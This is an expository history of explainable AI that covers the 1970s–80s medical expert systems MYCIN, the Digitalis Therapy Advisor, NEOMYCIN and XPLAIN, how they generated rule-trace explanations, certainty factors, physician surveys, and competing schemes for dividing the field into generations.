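# Three generations of explainable AI, from expert systems to deep-learning visualisation, and why each struggled to explain to users

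## What the three generations are and what users ask of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that builds programs that can explain their own conclusions. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a computer, or a loan officer who gets advice to refuse an applicant, has to decide whether to act on it, and the answer alone gives them little basis for deciding. The work began in the 1970s, largely with medical programs. The computer scientist William Clancey (2019), who worked on several of them, recalls that project teams at the time considered the ability to explain an obvious design requirement. The software has changed greatly since then, and so has the information available for building an explanation.

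### Rules and weights

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human experts. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) lists its parts: a knowledge base, which usually holds the rules; an interpreter, which applies them to the case; and an interface, through which the user queries the system. Its example rule comes from MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. Under this rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a laboratory staining test), is rod-shaped and lives without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is a bacterium called *Bacteroides*. MYCIN stored the rule as a short piece of code, but people had written it using concepts doctors already had words for. Each part of the code stood for one of those concepts,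 so a simple routine could translate the whole rule into readable English.

A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that people write. It is a large mathematical function made up of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers coming into it by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes on a new number. To train one for lending, engineers feed it thousands of past applications along with a record of who repaid. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. The weights, which may number in the billions, hold what the network has learned. An engineer can print every one of them, but there is usually no single weight that stands for "unsteady income", because the network spreads each such pattern across many units that work in parallel. There are therefore no written rules for a program to translate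 into plain language. Researchers call such a model a black box because, although they can inspect every number in it, they lack a way to interpret those numbers.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some models that learn from data, such as small decision trees, are as readable as any rule. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that a weighted sum, one of the simplest formulas, explains very little to a person once it has hundreds of terms. Readable rules can baffle people too, as happened with an early program for prescribing heart drugs.

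### One dose of digitalis

Digitalis is a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much of it is poisonous, and some patients tolerate far less than others. In the 1970s researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses. William Swartout added routines to explain the program and then described what was wrong with them (Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*).

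One of the program's checks concerned calcium. If the patient's serum calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75 for the dose; otherwise it set the factor to 1. On request, it would print these steps in English. This is an explanation in the narrow sense, a report of what the program does. A physician might also want a justification, the reason an action or a rule is correct. In this case, that means knowing why high calcium is a reason to give less digitalis. Both calcium and digitalis make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and several pacemakers firing at once can set off a dangerous arrhythmia. The Advisor could not supply this justification. The programmers had used that knowledge when they wrote the code, but the code ran without it, just as, in Swartout's comparison,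 someone can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

The calcium rule applies to every patient, so a printout of it is a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves in general. A local explanation covers one decision. The Advisor could produce global explanations by translating its code and local ones by translating a record of what the code had done in a particular run. For one patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the local explanation showed that the program had prompted for the condition, received the answer "present" and set the factor to 0.67.

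Writers on the subject often blur these two pairs of terms. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) note that local explanations are sometimes called justifications, and the 2019 review by an overlapping team uses the words that way in places. This usage is unfortunate because a local explanation can lack any justification. The myxedema printout, for example, is entirely local and gives no reason to think that 0.67 is the right number.

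The same printout also shows how much the needs of users and developers can differ. Users are the people who must act on the output, in this case physicians, and developers are those who build and repair the program. Around the step that changed the dose, the Advisor reported that it had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions" and added it to the "reasons of reduction". A programmer looking for a fault needs to see these bookkeeping steps, but Swartout thought they would more likely confuse a physician than enlighten one. He also observed that the printout never stated outright that the dose was going down. He did not measure whether physicians were confused, but his judgement is hard to dispute after reading the printout.

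An explanation may have several users, and no single text will serve all of them. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical program that recommends an unusual treatment. The physician wants to know which feature of the patient led to the recommendation and whether the reasoning fits what biologists know. The patient needs more basic information about the condition. A hospital administrator may mainly want to know whether the recommendation is biased against some group.

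### What people ask

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Digitalis Advisor and voice any question that occurred to them. He answered in the program's place and taped the sessions. Some questions were about method. One user wanted to know how the program had arrived at its target for the amount of drug in the body, which seemed low. Other questions were about reasons, such as why to make a temporary reduction. The answer was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can raise sensitivity to digitalis. Users also asked about wording, as when one could not tell whether "stable" kidney function meant normal or merely unchanging. The program's own routines could answer the question about method but not the one about reasons. The trial was informal, and Swartout did not analyse the transcripts systematically, so we can't tell from it how common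 each type of question is. It does show that doctors in training asked for justifications without prompting.

Mueller and colleagues compiled a longer list from the research literature in 2019. Besides "How does it work?" and "What did it just do?", it includes "What will it do next?", "What do I do if it gets it wrong?", "Why didn't it do z?" and a question about what the system would have done if some fact had been different. Replaying the program's steps does not directly answer most of these questions. A useful answer can also be very short. In an example from Confalonieri and colleagues, a borrower learns that the bank refused her because she earns £30,000 and that £45,000 would have been enough. This tells her what would have to change without explaining how the model works.

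Several of the questions on the list are about future behaviour. To answer them for themselves, users need a mental model, their own picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. A physician with a good mental model of the Digitalis Advisor would expect it to cut the dose for the next patient with high calcium, and would have some idea of when it is likely to go wrong. Mueller and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by whether it gives the user a good mental model. They conclude that a text or picture is only a candidate explanation until it has improved a particular person's understanding. Lacave and Díez (2004) had come close to this view in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, which defines explaining as presenting something so that the receiver understands it, learns from it and finds that it meets their expectations.

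If that is right, nobody can tell whether a program explains itself without trying its output on people. But their judgement is not a sufficient test. The 2019 review allows that a user may prefer an account that is simple and even misleading, and the 2021 paper warns that an explanation can persuade people without increasing their understanding. An explanation therefore also needs faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the system computed. The Digitalis Advisor's printouts were faithful because they came straight from the code. The two demands conflict in that case, because staying close to the code also filled the printouts with bookkeeping.

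### The scheme of Mueller and colleagues

The 2019 review gives the most explicit division of this history into generations. It was written for a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Clancey co-wrote it, so the account comes partly from someone who took part in the history.

In their account, the first generation began in the late 1970s, lasted about a decade, and consisted of expert systems that explained a conclusion by translating the rules behind it into English. By the mid-1980s researchers were acknowledging the weaknesses of this approach, and a second generation emerged, called "knowledge-based tutors", programs that taught a subject and inferred from a student's behaviour what the student understood. Despite the name, this generation also includes expert systems with better explanations, and it excludes tutors that only recorded right and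 wrong answers. After a long lull, a third generation appeared in the mid-2010s in response to neural networks and other machine-learned models.

Mueller and colleagues give two causes for this last revival. Users and outside parties could not tell how the new systems reached their decisions, and often the developers could not either. The second cause was new, because the people who built an expert system had entered its rules themselves and could read them back. Much of the research on neural networks, by contrast, has been intended for other researchers. Mueller and colleagues are rather pessimistic about the third generation. Its methods resemble those of the first in trying to expose the system's inner workings, but these are now much harder to expose. Researchers might therefore struggle to match even the explanations that their predecessors had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

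In a passage on lessons for the future, the authors write that systems of the first and second generations "generally ignored the goals, knowledge, abilities, and skills of the user". As worded, this claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of their chapter. A few pages earlier, they credit the second generation with user models, which are stored estimates of what a particular user knows or wants, and describe several programs that used them to adapt explanations. A tutoring program that infers what a student believes, for example, is taking the student's knowledge into account.

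"Second" is most likely a slip for "third". The sentence appears among comparisons of first-generation and third-generation systems, and the 2021 paper also complains that most recently proposed systems give every user the same explanation and ignore context. If so, the claim is that researchers learned to take account of the user in the 1980s and then forgot. This is more interesting than the literal claim and fits the authors' evidence better. It is still a generalisation, and the first generation had exceptions. In 1984 Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe, the creator of MYCIN, were already adjusting explanations to the user's level of expertise.

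### Other ways of counting

The phrase "second generation" was in use long before 2019, with a different meaning. Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, report that critics often dismissed first-generation systems such as MYCIN as "shallow" because their rules recorded only what experts had found to work. The second generation was meant to be deeper. Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, listed first-generation faults that the new systems should correct. These included explanations that merely played back rules without tailoring them to the user, but also rigid reasoning, tedious dialogues and knowledge bases that were difficult to modify. Explanation was one of five topics in *Second Generation Expert Systems*, a volume edited by David, Krivine and Simmons (1993).

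Swartout and Johanna Moore used the phrase in this older sense in 1993. Their second generation consisted of expert systems with explicit background knowledge, not tutors. The model was their own framework, the Explainable Expert System. As Swartout, Paris and Moore describe it in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, it recorded the justifications for the system's actions, its general strategies for solving problems and the meaning of its terms. Mueller and colleagues cite Swartout and Moore for the phrase but extend it to tutors. The two usages imply different reasons for the first generation's failure. The narrower one implies that the programs lacked the reasons behind their own rules, which more medical knowledge could supply, while the broader one implies that they knew nothing about their users, which more medical knowledge would not fix.

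Other historians don't divide the field into generations. Confalonieri and colleagues sort it by technology, into expert systems, machine learning, recommender systems (which suggest films or products) and hybrids of neural networks with symbolic rules, with no separate heading for tutors. Chari and colleagues also use four headings: knowledge-based systems, the Semantic Web (an effort to give web data a meaning that machines can process), cognitive assistants, which include tutors, and machine learning. They suggest that work on interpretable machine learning may be a "first generation" of explanation for such models, which is roughly the work that Mueller and colleagues count as the third. They also see a good deal of interest in explanation between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, where the 2019 review sees mostly a lull. Part of the disagreement is probably about whose work gets counted,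 since Deborah McGuinness, one of Chari's co-authors, built several of the systems they discuss from those years.

Lacave and Díez instead classify programs by whether they adapt to the user while running. By that standard, even Wallis and Shortliffe's system is non-adaptive, because it treated the user's level of expertise as a fixed setting. This distinction cuts across the generations, and it bears more directly on whether explanations served users than a program's date does.

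The dates do not support a strict sequence. SCHOLAR, often considered the first intelligent tutor, dates from 1970, before MYCIN. In 1977 the Digitalis Advisor could already describe how new information had changed its recommendation, an ability that Mueller and colleagues discuss under the second generation. GUIDON, a medical tutor that taught from MYCIN's rules, followed in 1979, when the first generation was only getting started.

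## Rule traces: how MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, became the model for explanation by rule trace, a record in English of the rules a program applied. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began work on it in 1972. They chose a problem in which advice could be useful, since a doctor often has to pick an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, which may take a day or two. In his *Foreword* to *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), which collects the project's papers, Allen Newell called MYCIN "the granddaddy of expert systems".

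The explanation facility grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the same book, Shortliffe had given the program a RULE command, which displayed the rule behind the current question, written in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings the team realised that the same display in English would help a physician, and wrote a translator. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, extended it so that a user could follow the whole chain of reasoning, and added HOW. This history gives some support to the view that rule traces suited builders first. But the team already had physicians in mind by 1973. That year Gorry, who worked on medical programs at MIT, argued in an essay that a program must explain itself in terms a physician can understand, and the essay impressed the team.

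### How a rule became a sentence

The team built MYCIN's rules from about 60 building blocks, called primitives. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example. The rule uses one primitive to join conditions, another to test whether an attribute of the organism has a given value, and a third to draw a conclusion. If the organism is Gram-negative and is a coccus (a spherical bacterium), the rule assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis.

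Every primitive came with an English template, a phrase with blanks. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the example of a condition that looks something up in a table. The lookup function has the template "the (2) associated with (1) is known". The translator turns the function's two arguments into English, then inserts "the portal of entry of the organism" (where it entered the body) in blank 1 and "list of likely pathogens" in blank 2. The resulting sentence is stilted but readable, and the same procedure handles nearly everything else in a rule.

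When an expert added a rule made from the existing primitives, MYCIN could display it in English immediately, so nobody had to write an explanation for each rule.

### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN started with a goal and looked for rules that could settle it, a method called backward chaining. Its overall goal was to recommend treatment, which required knowing whether the patient had an organism that needed treating. One rule concluded that an organism needs treating if it is causing significant disease, so the program checked whether the organism was significant. Another rule concluded that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could infer where the sample came from, so the program asked the physician.

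For laboratory results, the program asked the physician first and reasoned from its rules only if the physician did not know, which reversed its usual order. It tried every rule relevant to a goal, unless one gave an answer with certainty, because several pieces of weak evidence might add up to strong evidence.

As it worked, MYCIN built a history tree. Each entry recorded a goal, any question the program had asked about it, the rules it had tried and why any had failed. When a rule's conditions raised a new goal, that goal became a branch below the rule. In the example that Scott and colleagues published, the top goal is to identify an organism. Rule 003 could help to identify it but required the organism's category, and Rule 037 could help to establish the category but depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

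Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, describe explanation as movement around this tree. WHY moves up from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that produced it. If the program has not reached the conclusion yet, HOW leads to the rules it will try.

### Question 15

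In the published example, the physician has answered 14 questions, and MYCIN now asks whether the infection is hospital-acquired. The physician types WHY. The program first states how it has interpreted the word, in case the physician meant something else, and then replies that the information will help determine the organism's category. It says it has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, these facts give "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The same facts would also give weak evidence (0.1) for a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The reply ends with the number of the rule, 037.

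Typing WHY again moves the explanation up one goal, to why the program needs the category, which is to help identify the organism. Having established that the blood sample came from a sterile source, the program displays Rule 003. Under this rule, if the organism shares certain properties with at least one member of the category, there is evidence of 0.9 for each member that matches.

The program numbers every line of these replies so that the physician can question any of them. Line 1.3 gives the organism's need for oxygen. Asking HOW 1.3 brings up Rule 027, which had supported facultative at 0.8 and anaerobic (living without oxygen) at 0.2, so MYCIN chose facultative. Asking HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, brings the reply "You said so" and a reference to question 11.

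From the first reply, a physician could see why MYCIN was asking the question, and could easily spot a mistaken fact in the list and trace it to its origin. The trace is also faithful, since MYCIN generated it from the rules it was running. When the team changed Rule 037, the explanation changed too. The earlier version, which Shortliffe prints, required an aerobic organism and had no condition about hospitals.

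Rule 003 reads much worse than Rule 037. Its condition is that the organism and a member of the category "agree with respect to the following properties: air conformation". "Air" and "conformation" are apparently MYCIN's internal labels for oxygen requirement and growth pattern, which the translator printed side by side. Neither reply explains why an infection caught outside hospital should suggest the Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN contained no such explanation, a gap that Clancey later criticised at length and that Swartout's program XPLAIN tried to fill.

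Davis and colleagues also noticed that some steps up the tree were too trivial to display, so they let the physician add a number to the command. WHY 3, for example, covered about a third of the distance to the top goal. To measure distance, they gave each rule a length of −log(CF), where CF is the rule's strength. A rule that holds by definition has a strength of 1 and so a length of zero, while less certain rules are longer. They admitted that the measure was crude, because a good one would depend on what the person asking already knew.

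They were equally open about the facility's underlying assumption, that showing a rule or part of the program's reasoning is a reasonable explanation of what it did. They argued that the rules came from human experts trying to set down their own knowledge, and that if-then reasoning is familiar to everyone. This is plausible for Rule 037, but it is an argument about where rules come from, and the team offered it in place of a trial with physicians. In the same report, they conceded that a few rules were obscure to a newcomer even in English.

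### What the numbers meant

The strengths in these replies are certainty factors, which run from −1 to +1. A factor of +1 means that a statement is definitely true, −1 that it is definitely false, and 0 that there is either no evidence or balanced evidence. The expert who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor. The translator described evidence with a factor of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive", from 0.4 up to 0.8 as "suggestive", and below 0.4 as "weakly suggestive".

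Physicians could also attach a certainty to their own answers, so MYCIN had to calculate the certainty of conclusions drawn from doubtful facts. In Shortliffe's example, the certainty is 1.0 that an organism is Gram-negative, 0.8 that it is a rod and 0.6 that it is aerobic. For a rule that needs all three conditions, MYCIN takes the lowest value, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty factor, 0.8, which gives 0.48 for the conclusion. If any condition scores 0.2 or less, the program drops the rule.

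Often two rules support the same conclusion. If their contributions are x and y, both positive, the combined certainty is

x + y(1 − x).

Suppose one rule gives 0.8 and another gives 0.4. The first falls 0.2 short of certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap, which gives 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.88. The order of the rules does not affect the result, and the total can approach 1 but never pass it. Physicians could see how such a total built up. In one consultation, the physician had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and MYCIN's reply to a later question showed three rules raising this to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74.

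The 0.74 is a certainty factor, not a 74% probability. In practice, certainty factors mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The team had tried to derive them from probability theory, but the book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, calls that attempt flawed and describes the factors as rules of thumb. The formula also works poorly when many rules apply, because enough small pieces of evidence will push every candidate towards 0.99.

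None of this did much harm to MYCIN's advice. The team found that its experts needed only four or five grades of strength and that small changes in the numbers made little difference. The mixture matters more for explanation, because a physician who reads "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" cannot tell how much of the 0.8 reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

### Questions in plain English

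Physicians could use WHY and HOW while MYCIN was prompting them for information. For use after the consultation, the team built a separate question answerer that accepted typed English, though physicians could also call it up during a session. It could answer general questions, such as which drugs MYCIN would consider for *E. coli*, and questions about the case at hand.

Scott and colleagues show how the program answers the general question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" The program first replaces each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words. It then compares the result with about 50 sentence patterns and recognises a request for rules. Next it scores the remaining words to find which attribute the question is about, here whether an organism is a contaminant. Finally it searches for rules that draw a conclusion about that attribute, finds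 ten and offers to print them. It can find the conclusion inside a rule without running the rule because each primitive also has a list of its parts in a fixed order.

Questions about decisions that MYCIN had not made were harder to answer, since the history tree held no record of rules the program had never tried. When asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, the program searched for rules that could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus*. It found Rule 033, then checked why that rule had not applied. The rule required a coccus, and MYCIN had already recorded the organism as a rod. This directly answers "Why didn't it do z?", one of the user questions that Mueller and colleagues collected four decades later. MYCIN had no question type for what would have happened if some fact had been different, but a physician could use a CHANGE command to alter an earlier answer.

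The question answerer did not keep track of the conversation, so the user had to name the organism in every question, even when the previous question had been about the same one. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the team reviewed examples of poor answers in 1979 and 1980 and found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN had no model of the user, so it would give a student and a specialist the same reply.

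### Asking physicians what they wanted

The MYCIN team had always assumed that physicians would reject a program that could not explain itself. Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians about this in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 responded to a mailing sent to 149 Stanford faculty members and local physicians, a response rate of 41%.

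In one part of the questionnaire, the physicians rated 15 things that an advice-giving system should do or be, on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated the ability to explain its decisions to physicians highest, with a mean of 1.42. Never making an error in planning treatment came 13th, at −0.25, never making an incorrect diagnosis came 14th, at −0.45, and becoming the standard for acceptable medical practice came last.

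Teach and Shortliffe did not ask physicians to compare explanation with accuracy, so their survey does not show that physicians care more about explanation. Both items about accuracy required perfection, and a physician who knows that human consultants make mistakes can reject that standard while still insisting on good advice. No item concerned whether a system should be as accurate as a specialist. Teach and Shortliffe went further than their data when they wrote that physicians would clearly reject a dogmatic system even if its diagnoses were impressive.

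The sample is another difficulty. More than half of the physicians had signed up to learn about medical computing, and nearly all had ties to one university. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, but in their recommendations they saw no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. In their favour, the ratings of these demands hardly varied between groups of physicians, including those who had not attended the tutorial. It is still hard to infer much about rule traces in particular, because the item the physicians rated did not specify what kind of explanation it meant.

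### Why no clinic used MYCIN

Stanford's hospital never used MYCIN routinely, but not because the program gave poor advice. The team asked outside experts to judge recommendations for a set of difficult cases, and the experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own infectious disease specialists.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, blames mostly mundane obstacles. A physician who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, usually 50 or 60. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, but the team lacked the resources to connect the machines. MYCIN shared a research computer with other projects, and a consultation could take between 30 minutes and an hour when that machine was busy. The physician also had no way to volunteer information,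 however crucial, before the program prompted for it.

Moving the program elsewhere would have been expensive. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that wards and doctors' offices lacked the kind of computer MYCIN needed, so the team would have had to rewrite it for smaller machines. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, the team could find funding only for the AI side of the work. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and the computer scientists had become more interested in new designs. Demand was also low, because most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. The team stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge out of date.

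The closing chapter does include explanation in its list of features that might antagonise physicians, but after the typing, the duplicate data entry and the program's control of the conversation. It describes the view into the program's reasoning as too narrow for a physician to see quickly why MYCIN reasoned as it did. The developers abandoned the program before physicians had a chance to accept or reject it on the wards, so MYCIN's fate is poor evidence of whether rule traces would have worked for their users.

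The survey had pointed to the same practical problem. The second most important demand, with a mean rating of 1.14, was for a system that physicians could reach at any time and place. The group took this seriously in its next program, ONCOCIN, which helped manage chemotherapy for cancer patients. Before designing it, they studied how information moved through Stanford's oncology clinic. ONCOCIN replaced a form that physicians filled in by hand, let them enter facts in any order and needed only five to seven minutes at the terminal. It went into limited use at the clinic in May 1981.

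## Reasons missing from the rules, and systems built to supply them

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. That April he wrote an essay about why he found one of its shortest rules so hard to understand. The rule bars the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. MYCIN's WHY command would not have helped, because it could only have shown him the rule again.

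He gave a fuller answer in a 1983 journal article, which the MYCIN book reprints in edited form as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. By then he had tried to teach medical students with the tutor GUIDON and had been surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

### Stained teeth

MYCIN's tetracycline rule links a child's age directly to the decision not to prescribe the drug, leaving out the steps that justify it. In a young child, tetracycline settles in the growing bones and discolours the permanent teeth, which doctors regard as an undesirable change to the body. The omission did not harm MYCIN's advice in ordinary cases, because these steps are the same for every child.

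The missing steps matter more to someone deciding whether to follow the advice. Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal. A doctor who knows that tetracycline stains teeth can accept the staining and break the rule, but with only the rule, the doctor cannot tell whether the drug would disfigure the child or kill them.

It is not obvious how many of the missing steps an explanation should include, because each one rests on further steps. The tetracycline chain, for example, soon leads into the chemistry of how molecules bond. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a pattern they already know, so where to stop depends on the listener's knowledge. Most of MYCIN's rules against giving a drug rest on some undesirable change to the body, such as blackened teeth, and people don't need to be told why that is undesirable.

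Some of MYCIN's rules identify an organism by its properties, while others state definitions or everyday facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Clancey thought it was enough to say what kind of rule each of these was. The difficult rules were causal ones, which depend on some process in the body.

He wrote a small program to explain 40 causal rules about bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It related each rule to a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule linked alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*. The program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and makes the patient more vulnerable to infection. This explanation is much better than the rule alone, but readers still have to know that *Diplococcus* normally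 lives in the mouth and throat and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

### What Rule 543 leaves out

Clancey's main example was Rule 543, which concerns steroids. It applies if the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It then concludes that the cause may be *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.4, or one of two other bacteria. Clancey sorted the knowledge that a reader would need but the rule lacks into support, structure and strategy.

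Support is the reason the rule is correct. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body, such as *E. coli*.

Structure is the system of categories that the rule relies on. Bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, which is a kind of infection. Steroid treatment is one of several conditions that make a patient a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The bacteria in the rule are among the unusual causes of meningitis. MYCIN's rules used such categories without recording how they were related, and nothing in its knowledge base stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

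Strategy is the plan that determines when to consider steroids. A physician might ask about them when looking for anything that would widen the range of possible causes.

MYCIN did have some strategy, but its developers had encoded it only in the order of the conditions. The program checked conditions from first to last, so putting "meningitis" before "bacterial" made it work from the general to the specific. WHY displayed the conditions as a plain list, and the program could not explain why one came before another.

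A similar rule about alcoholism requires the patient to be over 17. This condition keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. Someone reading the trace could easily mistake it for medical evidence about the bacteria.

In other places the order had no reason behind it. When several rules could help with the same goal, MYCIN tried them by number, which reflected the order in which the team had entered them. The alcoholism rule, number 535, came before the steroid rule, so MYCIN considered alcoholism first. In one consultation the program asked in turn about surgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infection in hospital, two illnesses of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. These questions followed no line of thought, though a student might well look for one.

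MYCIN's traces were accurate, but Clancey argued that an explanation system may have to do more than "just read back reasoning steps". It might also need to summarise the steps and relate them to a model of the disease and a way of solving the problem. Randall Davis, one of MYCIN's builders, had pointed out in 1976 that the system lacked the knowledge to justify its rules or explain its planning.

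### NEOMYCIN's separate procedure

Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN that separated the diagnostic procedure from the medical facts. The procedure consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and metarules, which are rules for carrying them out. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) counts 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine.

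One metarule directs the program to pursue any unusual causes of the disease it is considering. For bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the unusual causes in a separate classification of diseases and adds them to its list of hypotheses. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for some of them, but the program first asks whether the patient is a compromised host, because a physician would normally start with the broader question.

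NEOMYCIN records each task it starts and each metarule it applies, and its WHY command translates this record. In a sample consultation, a 42-year-old woman has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When the program asks whether she has a fever, its reply to WHY is that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When it later asks whether she has been in hospital recently, its reply is that it is looking generally into her medical history to get a fuller picture, and that some general questions remain. MYCIN could not give an answer like the second, because it could only cite a rule that needed the fact.

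Users could also ask for an abstract version of an answer, which stated the general principle without mentioning Mary. At the start of a session, they said whether they were experts in medicine or in the system, and the program adjusted a few terms accordingly. Medical experts read that fever "is strongly associated with" infection, while system experts read that it "triggers" the hypothesis.

The answer about fever still doesn't explain why fever should indicate infection. NEOMYCIN supplied strategy and structure but not support, the justification for a rule. Clancey found support missing from every expert system he compared, including his own. NEOMYCIN could not justify its metarules either, and some of them were in an arbitrary order because Clancey had no theory of which should come first.

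Hasling and colleagues also mention trials, without giving numbers or details, which showed that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. The researchers thought this unsurprising, but it is awkward for a system meant to become the basis for teaching students.

### A program that records why it was written

William Swartout had found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which could report that it was reducing a dose but not why. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) describes an automatic programmer, called the Writer, which he built to produce the Advisor's code and record its own decisions as it did so. Programmers could instead have written a reason beside each step by hand, but they would have had to foresee every question and might have changed a step without updating the text.

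The Writer draws on two stores of knowledge. The first is the domain model, which holds facts and causal links of the sort medical students learn in their first two years. In the digitalis model, high serum calcium, low potassium and digitalis all increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of rival pacemakers to take over. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The model does not cover what to do about this.

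The second store holds domain principles, which are general methods of the kind students pick up later by watching experienced doctors. The goal of one principle is to anticipate a drug's toxicity. It includes a pattern, called the domain rationale, that fits any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. Its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise leave the dose unchanged. The principle is not specific to calcium or digitalis, so it could be used for other drugs too.

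The Writer begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle for that goal and compares its pattern with the domain model. High calcium fits, because both calcium and digitalis can lead to fibrillation through automaticity. The Writer then fills in the general method to get a specific one: if serum calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis. It does the same for low potassium. It keeps dividing goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplying two numbers, and it stores the whole tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

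A patient may have both high calcium and low potassium, so the Writer has to combine the two methods. It first checks in the model that neither condition causes the other, since otherwise the program might cut the dose twice for a single problem. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. It then applies the reductions one after the other. Each must multiply the dose by a fraction, because subtracting fixed amounts could produce a dose below zero.

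### Calcium at 13

When the finished program asks for the patient's serum calcium, a physician can type "why?". The old Advisor would have replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The new program replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that increased calcium also increases automaticity, and that it therefore reduces the dose if calcium is high. Because it has just explained low potassium, it can shorten this answer by comparing the two cases.

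In Swartout's worked example, the patient's calcium is 13, above the program's threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. It can display this formula with the value and meaning of each term.

The physician can now find out why the dose went down, but not why it went down by a fifth or why the threshold is 11. Both numbers differ from the old Advisor's, and neither version includes a reason to prefer its own values. The causal links in the domain model have no weights. When XPLAIN needed a constant, it prompted the developer to enter one, so the program still lacked whatever reasons the developer had for choosing 0.8.

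XPLAIN did let Swartout remove the bookkeeping that had cluttered the old printouts. He could mark a step in a general method as relevant only to computer specialists, and the program would then omit every instance of that step from its explanations to physicians.

Having to state the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old Advisor had reduced the dose for patients with myxedema because the condition supposedly made them more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new domain model, its effects did not combine with the others as the principle required. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The old printout had accurately described the program's faulty reasoning about myxedema. This is strong evidence that writing down justifications helps developers,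 though it doesn't show whether it helps users.

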